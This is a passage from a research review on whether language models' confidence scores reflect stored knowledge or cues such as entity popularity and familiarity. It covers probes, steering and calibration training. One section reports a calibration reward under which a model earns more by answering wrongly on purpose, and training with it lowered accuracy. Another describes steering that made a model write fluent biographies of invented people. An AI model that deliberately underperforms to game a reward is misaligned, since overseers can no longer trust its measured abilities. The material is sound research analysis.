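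KEEN's estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 on entities from PopQA, with about five questions for each, across six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna families. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

The popularity baseline is weaker than it should be because raw page views give enormous weight to a few extremely famous entities. Taking the logarithm corrects this. In a second test, raw page views correlated with the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B at 0.37, a logarithmic version at 0.65, and KEEN at 0.66. A footnote reports that KEEN also had the higher correlation in the other comparisons, without giving the margins.

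KEEN also seems to rely on the type of entity. Gottesman and Geva translated the activations into words from the model's vocabulary and found that the words that raised the estimate included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". The models did have above-average knowledge of politicians, sports teams and films. These categories can be used without access to the activations, so a fair baseline would combine the logarithm of page views with the type of entity.

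The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because neither of those cues changes. For each of 20 entities, Gottesman and Geva separately fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on paragraphs from that entity's Wikipedia page. They kept the probe they had trained on the original model. Average accuracy on questions about the taught entities rose by 0.16, and KEEN's estimates rose by 0.18, whereas a score based on page views would not have changed.

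This is good evidence that KEEN measures something inside the model, but it might be measuring familiarity rather than knowledge of facts, because reading several paragraphs about a person also makes the name more familiar. KEEN also gives only one number per entity. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it can estimate how much a model knows about Napoleon but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

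When fine-tuning on one entity made the model worse at questions about others, KEEN's estimates for those others stayed about the same. In 85 such cases selected by Gottesman and Geva, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average estimate went from 0.46 to 0.49. When they moved the activations for the affected entity's name past most of the fine-tuned later layers, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The facts were still in the model, but it had stopped producing them. KEEN was right about what the activations contained, but its estimates were about twice the model's actual accuracy.

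Models can fail to produce a stored fact even without fine-tuning. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, collected facts that Llama 2 7B gave correctly under one wording but not another. For example, it could complete a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise, but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was unclear. They read off the model's top candidate at each layer. At the layer where the right answer did best, it was the top candidate 78% of the time when the model went on to answer correctly and 31% of the time when it didn't. In 200 failures, the type of error had no significant connection with page views. A confidence score for a particular question therefore has to predict whether the model will produce the fact under that wording, which can't be determined from the entity's fame or from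 whether the fact is stored.

### Teaching one fact at a time

An auditor can separate familiarity with an entity from stored facts about it by teaching the model only one of two missing facts. For example, if a model knows neither the birthplace nor the doctoral adviser of an obscure chemist, the auditor can fine-tune it on the birthplace alone. How the frozen score then changes should depend on whether it uses familiarity or stored facts.

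| What the score depends on | Birthplace (taught) | Adviser (not taught) | Questions about other chemists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, topic, wording | No change | No change | No change |
| Familiarity of the name | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Stored facts | Rises | No change | No change |

Real scores will probably mix these effects. If confidence rises by 0.60 on the birthplace, 0.35 on the adviser and 0.10 on other chemists, then 0.10 of the rise is a general effect of the fine-tuning, 0.25 is tied to the name, and 0.25 is specific to the fact. The auditor needs many such entities, both famous and obscure, and should teach each fact in several wordings and test it in another.

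*Believe It or Not* (2025) sorts facts by how plausible they are to the model before they are implanted. Events from after training ended are the easiest to work with, because nothing in the training text contradicts them. Researchers can use false facts to test whether a confidence score follows the consistency of the model's answers, as the trained scores of Yax and colleagues did on unfamiliar topics. Teaching a model a wrong birthplace makes it give that answer reliably, so a score that follows consistency should rise even though the answer is wrong.

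The adapters that Yax and colleagues trained to predict accuracy left the network unable to answer questions. To use this kind of score, the auditor would have to switch the adapters off to check that the model has learned the fact, then switch them on again to read its confidence.

Side effects are the main threat. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on new people quickly erodes what a model knew about earlier ones, and that mixing old material into the training only partly prevents this. It also found that models make overconfident predictions about people they have never seen as soon as they start learning about others. The design includes questions about other chemists to catch effects like these.

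Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to replace a chosen fact. It is more precise than fine-tuning on text but has side effects. In *CaseEdit* (2025), a single edit moved most of the probability in a multiple-choice question from the old answer to the new one, but the model became less certain of that first edit as further edits accumulated. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) ranked a model's judgments from most to least trusted and measured the average error rate as more of them were accepted. A series of edits raised this average by 0.07 to 0.13, against at most 0.005 in controls, without lowering the model's accuracy. The study concerns judging evidence rather than one's own knowledge, but it suggests that an auditor should make few edits and not rely on accuracy to reveal the damage.

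An auditor can also reverse the experiment by removing a fact from the model. The auditor should then check whether the fact is gone or only suppressed, since KEEN's estimates did not change when facts were suppressed.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, gives a reason to expect that scores will pick up familiarity. Brzezinka summarises two studies from 2025. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to find features that respond to known or unknown entities. They showed that changing these features alters whether the model refuses or invents an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in which the model declines to answer by default and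 recognising a name suppresses the refusal. This goes wrong when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. For example, a model asked for the name of a famous footballer's grandmother might recognise the footballer and make up a name instead of declining to answer.

Unlike a surface cue, a familiarity signal depends on what the particular model has read. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) measured how closely this signal follows popularity. He collected 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of page views, and added 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, he trained a probe to distinguish the most viewed entities from the invented ones, then used it to score all the real ones. The table shows results for the largest model in each family.

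| Model | Correlation of familiarity with page views | AUROC, real against invented names | Refusals in 1,200 answers about real entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0 |
| PLLuM-12B (adapted to Polish) | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 0.87 | 533 |

Familiarity correlates with Polish page views in the models trained heavily on Polish text and hardly at all in the others. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3's correlation stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Two before-and-after comparisons give stronger evidence that the training text is the cause. The PLLuM developers trained existing models further on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The entities and their page views stayed the same, so the change came from the added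 training on Polish text.

The probes separate real from invented names well in all four models, but part of this separation comes from spelling. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. Training the probes on very popular entities also ties their scores somewhat to popularity.

Brzezinka's earlier study of Bielik models showed that a familiar name is a poor guide to whether the model has the facts. Among the famous athletes, separating correct from invented answers was much harder than recognising the names. The best result was an AUROC of 0.93 for the largest model, but other models and thresholds gave inconsistent results, and one probe did worse than a chance benchmark. Checking how far five sampled answers agreed in meaning gave an AUROC of up to 0.87. The models also rarely used the signal. In 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes,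 they refused twice and hedged once.

Familiarity does carry some information about errors beyond what fame provides. In the later study, it still helped to predict wrong answers from Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka accounted for page views and type of entity. The Qwen result is based on very few successes, because the model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 entities.

### Steering familiarity

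Brzezinka tested whether familiarity affects what a model does by changing it directly in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four models that refused. He subtracted the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from those for famous ones to get a direction that represents familiarity, then added or subtracted this direction at one layer while the model generated its answers.

Making famous athletes look unfamiliar to the model raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Making obscure and invented athletes look familiar lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Steering with random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and mostly garbled the text.

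The steering changed whether the model answered but gave it no new facts, which makes the experiment the reverse of teaching a fact. The same method could test a learned confidence score. If steering the model to treat an obscure name as familiar raises the score while the answers stay just as wrong, the score depends on familiarity.

Brzezinka tested only one model, on 42 athletes of each kind. He also steered at every step of the answer, so the results don't show that the model normally assesses a name through the same direction. The direction could also partly represent fame, or the difference between real and made-up names. Familiarity isn't the only influence on refusals. Without steering, Gemma refused 52% to 64% of the time on real people and 3% of the time on cities, which looks like a general tendency to refuse biographical questions.

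### How a model computes its stated confidence

KEEN and the familiarity probes read a model's internal signals before it answers. When a model states its confidence in an answer it has given, it seems to do most of the computation for that rating after this point. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own short answer and then a request for a confidence rating. They tested whether the model works out the rating when it reaches the request or has already done so by the end of the answer.

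They found that it had largely done so by the line break that follows the answer. A probe on the activations there accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the rating (R² of about 0.75). At the colon just before the answer, R² was about 0.2.

Probes show only what information is present, so the researchers also changed the activations. Steering them at the line break raised or lowered the rating, while steering at the colon had no effect. When the line-break activations from a question with a low rating were copied into one with a high rating, the rating fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. In a shortened prompt, blocking the model's attention to the line break when it gave its rating changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a neighbouring token. Information may therefore also reach the rating by other routes.

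Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question and does not simply report how probable its words were. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, against 38% for the line-break activations at one layer. (The second figure is well below 0.75, so the exact share depends on the analysis.)

The stated ratings contain information that the average token probability does not, but they were slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. This extra information could be a judgment of fit, but it could also be the entity's fame or the topic, since the comparison included no measure of either. Adding page views and topic to the comparison would show how much they account for.

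The timing counts against the simplest popularity account, in which the rating depends mainly on how famous the entity's name is. The model has read the name before it answers, so under that account the activations at the colon should predict the rating well. Fame could still affect the rating later, because the model can attend to the question when it reaches the line break.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

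Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four answer options each and recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled for calibration. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer. It declined 57% of the time, mostly when its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. The other predictors were question difficulty, the availability of relevant text and the content of the question, but did not include popularity.

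Steering Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly changed how often it declined to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest setting toward low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting toward high confidence. Most of the effect came from moving probability between the real options and the option to decline, and about a quarter came from a change in how much confidence the model needed before answering.

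These results show that confidence affects behaviour, but not that it tracks knowledge. At the low-confidence setting, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high setting, it answered 93.0% and got 53.7% right. If the second group includes the first and the steering didn't change the answers, Gemma got about 51% of the extra questions right, only about 9 points lower than its accuracy at the low setting. Its activations just before answering also predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

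In the same study, when the model could see the answer options, activations just before the answer predicted its stated confidence with an R² of 0.39. This suggests that the model can start its evaluation before it commits to an answer if it has candidates to compare. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, R² was close to zero. If the ratings followed the fame of the question's subject, activations at that point should have partly predicted them. The probe could have missed this effect, though, because it read only one token and because fame may vary less among SimpleQA's hard questions than in ordinary trivia.

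Neither study used models trained specifically to predict their own correctness. Such training could draw on the same evaluation, or it could give more weight to cues that the untrained ratings neglect. A model trained to predict P(IK) has to do so at the end of the question, where these ratings had barely begun to form.

### Whether judging the answer avoids the problem

A score based on how well an answer fits the question avoids one form of the popularity problem, because it can help tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the question asks who directed a film, the film's fame can't help with this, because it is the same whichever director the model names.

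But a judgment of fit can also rely on a shortcut. A film's producer is associated with it almost as strongly as its director, and several models' untrained confidence was higher for wrong answers that often appear alongside the film or song in question. A judgment of fit also isn't specific to the model that gave the answer.

An auditor can test for this by having the model rate three answers to the same question: the right director, the film's producer, and an equally famous director with no connection to the film. If the model gives the first two similar confidence and only the third a low rating, it is probably detecting association. The test is sharper if the model does not know who directed the film and is then fine-tuned on the director's name, with no mention of the producer. The producer is still as closely associated with the film as before, so confidence in that wrong answer should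 stay the same if it is based on association and fall if it is based on stored facts.

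## Training confidence to depend less on cues

If a model's confidence depends on an entity's fame or on associations instead of stored facts, its developer can change the training labels, the questions, the signal used to compute the confidence score, or the reward. Few of the studies that propose such changes test whether the trained score relies less on cues, so most of the evidence is indirect. A developer can also do the opposite and deliberately use the cues as inputs to the score.

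### Choosing the labels

In the worked example, accuracy is 80% on famous entities and 20% on obscure ones. The popularity score is therefore 0.8 for famous entities and 0.2 for obscure ones, while the knowledge score is 0.95 if the fact is stored and 0.05 if it is not. The table gives each score's average squared penalty under three kinds of label.

| Label for each question | Popularity score | Knowledge score |
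|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of its group (famous or obscure) | 0 | 0.1125 |
| One graded answer | 0.16 | 0.0475 |
| Success rate over many answers to the question | 0.1125 | 0 |

As noted earlier, group averages favour the popularity score. But they remove most of the luck in individual grades, and they are good enough if users only want to know how reliable the model is on a given kind of question.

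A single graded answer favours the knowledge score and takes the least work per question. It can also be used to train a score to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which a success rate can't do. But it is noisy, because the model sometimes gets a stored fact wrong or correctly guesses one it hasn't stored.

Repeated sampling removes that noise. The knowledge score's advantage stays at 0.1125, so the incentive to give up the cue is no larger, but the advantage is easier to detect in a small training set. However, repeated sampling covers fewer facts for the same amount of computation, since ten answers to each of 1,000 questions take as much as one answer to each of 10,000.

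*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) used repeated sampling to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers sampled five answers to each training question, had a larger model grade them, and used the share of correct answers as the question's "knowledge score". On HaluEval, a set of general questions, 48% of questions scored 0, 12% scored 1, and 40% fell in between. For many in the middle group, a single grade would have depended on luck. Five samples reduce the role of luck but don't remove it. A question that the model answers correctly one time in five still has a 33% chance of scoring 0.

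A question with knowledge score *s* then gets the weight (5*s* + 1)/6 in fine-tuning, so a fact the model never produced counts a sixth as much as one it always produced. If the score is 0, the target answer also ends with a marker meaning "I don't know". The label for doubt is therefore still yes or no, and differences among nonzero scores only affect how much each question counts.

The table compares this method with R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts training questions into known and unknown. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and error rates in the paper.

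| Test questions | Method | Right answers marked "I don't know" | Wrong answers marked "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% |

Knowledge weighting puts the marker on far fewer right answers, but it also misses many more wrong ones. The low weight on questions that scored 0 may partly explain this, because only those questions teach the model to use the marker. None of the competing methods predicts from the question alone, so the results don't rule out that the model learned to recognise difficult subjects.

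Wang and colleagues sample 50 answers to each mathematics problem and calculate the success rate *q*. They set each answer's target confidence halfway between *q* and the answer's own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If *q* is 0.6, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. These targets distinguish right answers from wrong ones and still average to *q* for each problem. But a model that could recognise every wrong answer would learn to report 0.3 for the wrong answers in this example, when 0 would be accurate.

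### Balancing the training questions

A developer can also remove the cue's predictive value by keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each level of popularity, and within each topic and format. In the worked example, this leaves 200 right and 200 wrong answers about famous entities and the same numbers about obscure ones. Fame then no longer predicts whether an answer is right, so a score has to use other information to beat a constant 0.5. This discards 60% of the data, but giving the rarer outcome more weight would have the same effect without discarding any.

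Balancing also distorts the probabilities, and does so differently for famous and obscure entities. It discards most of the right answers about famous entities but keeps every wrong one, including mistakes on facts the model has stored. If a confidence score could use both an entity's fame and whether the model has stored the fact, training would set it to 0.83 for a stored fact about a famous entity and 0.99 for one about an obscure entity, even though the model answers both correctly 95% of the time. In ordinary use, the score would average 0.69 on famous entities, where accuracy is 0.80, and 0.31 on obscure ones, where accuracy is 0.20.

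The developer can correct this with the ordinary accuracy *a* at each level of popularity. If a probability is written as odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, the correction is

corrected odds = balanced odds × *a* / (1 − *a*).

The odds are 4.75 × 4 = 19 for the famous entity and 76 × 0.25 = 19 for the obscure one, which is a probability of 0.95 in both cases. The correction explicitly uses popularity, but here it removes a dependence on fame that balancing created.

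Recalibrating on an ordinary mix of questions, without using popularity, would also work in this example, because one adjustment can map both 0.83 and 0.99 to 0.95. It would work less well for a score that is a poor indicator of whether the model has stored the fact. After balancing, that score would be close to 0.5 for every entity, so a single adjustment would leave it too low for famous entities and too high for obscure ones.

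The mix of right and wrong answers also has a large effect on measured calibration. Ni and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers whenever a model's accuracy on a dataset was below 25% or above 75%. The average calibration error of the models' token probabilities was 0.356 with this balancing and 0.513 without it. They did not balance within levels of popularity, so their results don't show whether doing so makes a confidence score depend less on popularity.

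Removing a question format that acts as a cue is simpler than balancing. Seo and colleagues dropped HotpotQA questions that offer a choice of two answers. This lowered the AUROC (multiplied by 100) of a question-only predictor from 68.37 to 55.37, but that of a probe on LLaMA-3-8B's activations only from 80.58 to 73.17. On Mintaka, dropping yes-or-no and numerical questions lowered the question-only predictor's AUROC by less than three points. Neither removal nor balancing deals with unmeasured cues, and page views are too crude a measure for balancing questions about obscure people.

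Wang and colleagues balance their data by target instead of by cue, drawing the same number of answers for each target value. Without balancing, 61% of their targets would be exactly 0 or 1. They fine-tune Qwen3-8B on the balanced set and then apply reinforcement learning on an unbalanced set of problems, which can correct the model's probabilities.

Fine-tuning alone cut calibration error on eight general question sets from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. A shortcut learned from mathematics problems could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary overfitting. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with the squared penalty brought AUROC to 0.71, compared with 0.69 for reinforcement learning alone.

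### Answering in one word

Seo and colleagues changed the signal rather than the training data. Their method, Semantic Compression by Answering in One Word (SCAO), instructs the model to answer in a single word and averages the highest probabilities for the first token. Ordinary answers often begin with "The" or repeat the subject of the question, so the first token can have a high probability whether or not the model has any relevant knowledge. When they asked LLaMA-3-8B to explain *Breaking Dawn*, the ordinary answer began by repeating the title. With the one-word instruction, the top candidate for the first token was the start of "Twilight", the series the book belongs to.

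They also argue that one number can hold little information about topic or format, whereas a probe could extract that information from thousands of activations. The table gives AUROCs, multiplied by 100, on topics absent from training. The Mintaka questions also exclude yes-or-no and numerical types.

| Score for LLaMA-3-8B | ParaRel | Mintaka | Explain (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token confidence | 59.51 | 69.23 | 50.57 |
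| One-word confidence | 73.12 | 75.51 | 62.28 |
| Probe | 70.34 | 72.79 | 68.55 |
| Probe and one-word confidence | 76.09 | 74.89 | 70.04 |
| Question-only predictor | 57.55 | 61.62 | 61.89 |

On the two sets with short answers, one-word confidence beats both the probe and the question-only predictor, with almost no training and only one extra token of output. On familiar ParaRel topics, it scores well below the probe (69.23 against 88.76), so a developer who expects the same topics in use would do much worse by relying on it alone.

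On Explain, one-word confidence is barely better than the question-only predictor. This is unsurprising, since an explanation contains many claims and the model may know only some of them. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that long answers need methods that don't rely only on the model's internal state.

One-word confidence, though a single number, can still depend on surface cues. Famous entities and questions with few plausible answers, such as those about a person's native language, may make the first token more predictable. Seo and colleagues apply the Approximate Question-side Effect only to activations, so it can't establish whether one-word confidence depends on these cues. An auditor could instead check whether adding one-word confidence improves a baseline that already includes page views and question type.

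### Rewarding accurate confidence

With reinforcement learning, the developer also chooses how much the model earns for each combination of confidence and outcome. Tan and colleagues derived conditions under which a reward never makes it worthwhile to answer wrongly on purpose. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. The slopes must satisfy

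*f*′(*c*) / (*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*) / *c* ≤ 0,

and at confidence near zero a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The first condition makes honest confidence optimal, and together they ensure that a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

The squared penalty breaks the rule if its weight is twice that of correctness. An honest answer with chance *p* of being right then gets an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below 0.5, so failing on purpose gets a higher reward. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the supporting text. The model's accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when it was trained for correctness alone. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero.

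Deliberate failure can also strengthen a shortcut. If a model fails on purpose whenever a question looks hard, the question's appearance predicts the grade almost perfectly, so training barely penalizes confidence based on appearance.

Rewards that meet the conditions can still differ in which errors they penalise more. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards, which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. In the worked example, switching from the popularity score to the knowledge score would raise the average reward by 0.15 under this reward and by 0.11 under the squared penalty. Because the knowledge score does better under both, changing the reward does little to fix a score that can't draw on the relevant information. The asymmetric reward also lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though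 in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), introduced by Damani and colleagues in 2025, combines a point for correctness with a Brier penalty, the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the correctness of its answer (1 or 0). A model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.69 on that dataset and an average of 0.68 on six others. A separate model fine-tuned on graded answers dropped from 0.66 on HotpotQA to 0.58 on the other datasets. RLCR's calibration transferred less well than its AUROC, with calibration error rising from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other datasets.

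In RLCR's training data, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question, so a careful reader could often see that evidence was missing. The model may have learned to assess the evidence in its prompt, which is useful but different from assessing what is stored in its weights.

Neither study checked its scores against a question-only baseline. Tan and colleagues compared rewards with one another, and every method that Damani and colleagues compared with RLCR used more than the question. A fair baseline for RLCR would also need the supplied paragraphs as input.

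### Training self-knowledge directly

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, set out to train self-knowledge while ruling out such heuristics. They ask a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. Their measure, d′type2, compares how often the model says yes on questions it gets right (the hit rate) with how often it says yes on those it gets wrong (the false-alarm rate):

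d′type2 = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z is again the position on the standard normal curve. Their figures imply that GPT-5.2 said yes on 95.3% of the TriviaQA questions it got right and 76.8% of those it got wrong. Its result is therefore 1.676 − 0.734, or about 0.94. A model that says yes to everything gains nothing, however accurate its answers are.

If an answer without the marker counts as a yes, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning scores 1.37 on this measure for HaluEval, 0.81 for MedQA and 1.03 for SciQ, compared with 1.25, 0.57 and 0.77 for R-Tuning. It therefore separates right from wrong answers somewhat better than R-Tuning, and it also uses the marker less.

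However, d′type2 corrects for a habit of saying yes but not for the use of cues. In the worked example, a model that said yes to every famous entity and no to every obscure one would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′type2 of 1.68. This is higher than the d′type2 of any model Park and colleagues tested.

Their training method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), creates many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights. Each copy earns one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matches the grade. ESMA then shifts the original weights toward the changes in the higher-scoring copies. If the chance of a correct answer is *p*, saying yes earns 2*p* points on average and saying no earns 1, so the best policy is to say yes when *p* exceeds one half.

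ESMA raised d′type2 on TriviaQA from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5-3B, and to between 0.89 and 0.94 for four other small models. It also brought the AUROC of the three Qwen models' confidence to about 0.75. Because training and testing both used TriviaQA, some of this improvement could come from the models learning which questions in that set tend to be hard.

Park and colleagues also tested the models with a new prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Qwen2.5-3B's choice to answer or decline matched its correctness 78% of the time after ESMA, compared with 60% before, so the model probably hadn't just learned to respond to one prompt. They also report improvements on other datasets and in other languages, but popularity could still be a useful cue in those tests.

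The most informative control used invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of the questions in FictionalQA, a dataset about events that never happened, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. They then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA. On FictionalQA, d′type2 rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although ESMA hadn't trained the model to judge its knowledge of these events. Because the events are fictional, real-world fame can't explain the increase.

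Familiarity could still explain the result. An accuracy of about one half suggests that the test included both taught and untaught questions. The model might answer yes because a question is familiar from fine-tuning, whether or not it can retrieve the answer. Familiarity is model-side information, but not necessarily information about the fact. Teaching only one fact about each event, as in the chemist example, would distinguish familiarity from knowledge of the fact.

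The main experiments include neither a question-only baseline nor a second model trained to predict the first model's grades, so ESMA's TriviaQA scores don't show how much model-side information it uses. The evidence that it uses such information is still stronger than the evidence for the calibration rewards.

### Using cues openly

Many users just need a probability they can rely on, so a developer might reasonably use every helpful cue to estimate it for them. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from its token probability, the popularity of the question's entity, the popularity of the answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both. Averaged over six models and three datasets, confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 and calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050.

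Popularity accounts for little of the improvement in calibration. The same kind of network given only the token probability had a calibration error of 0.052. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy, had a lower error of 0.038 and reduced confidence in wrong answers to 0.305. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) applied isotonic regression to a model's stated confidence on PopQA and reduced calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, using no new information about the question or the model's memory.

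The cues mainly improve the ranking of answers. Adding co-occurrence to the token probability raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. A cut-off on token probability alone classified 77.1% of answers correctly, and adding all three cues raised this to 83.7%. Adding only the popularity of the question's entity, the one cue a reader can get from the question, raised it to just 77.9%. Most of the gain came from co-occurrence, which amounts to a rough check of the answer against Wikipedia.

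This helps a user who has to decide which answers to verify. If 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right, the user can weigh the effort of checking against the risk of an error, whether the score came from the model or from an encyclopedia. But the Wikipedia counts for a given question and answer would be the same if the model had never learned the fact. Token probability is the only input that depends on the model's memory, so improving on that input alone can't show that the model has become better at reporting what it has learned. Adding co-occurrence also improved predictions for models whose answers the network had not trained on, raising AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861.

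The confidence estimates are reliable only when the questions resemble those used in training. When Ni and colleagues applied the network with co-occurrence to a different dataset, its calibration error was 0.147, compared with 0.041 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Both figures are for the original mix of right and wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues make updating easier by looking up a model's graded past attempts instead of retraining it, so new results can affect confidence as soon as someone grades them. On agent tasks, withholding the least confident 10% of attempts raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

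A developer who wants both reliable confidence estimates and evidence of the model's self-knowledge can keep two scores. The first uses only the model's own signals, and the developer freezes it before computing the second. The second combines the first with entity popularity, topic and past results to give the probability that users see. An auditor can then test the first score for shortcuts and the second for calibration on current questions.
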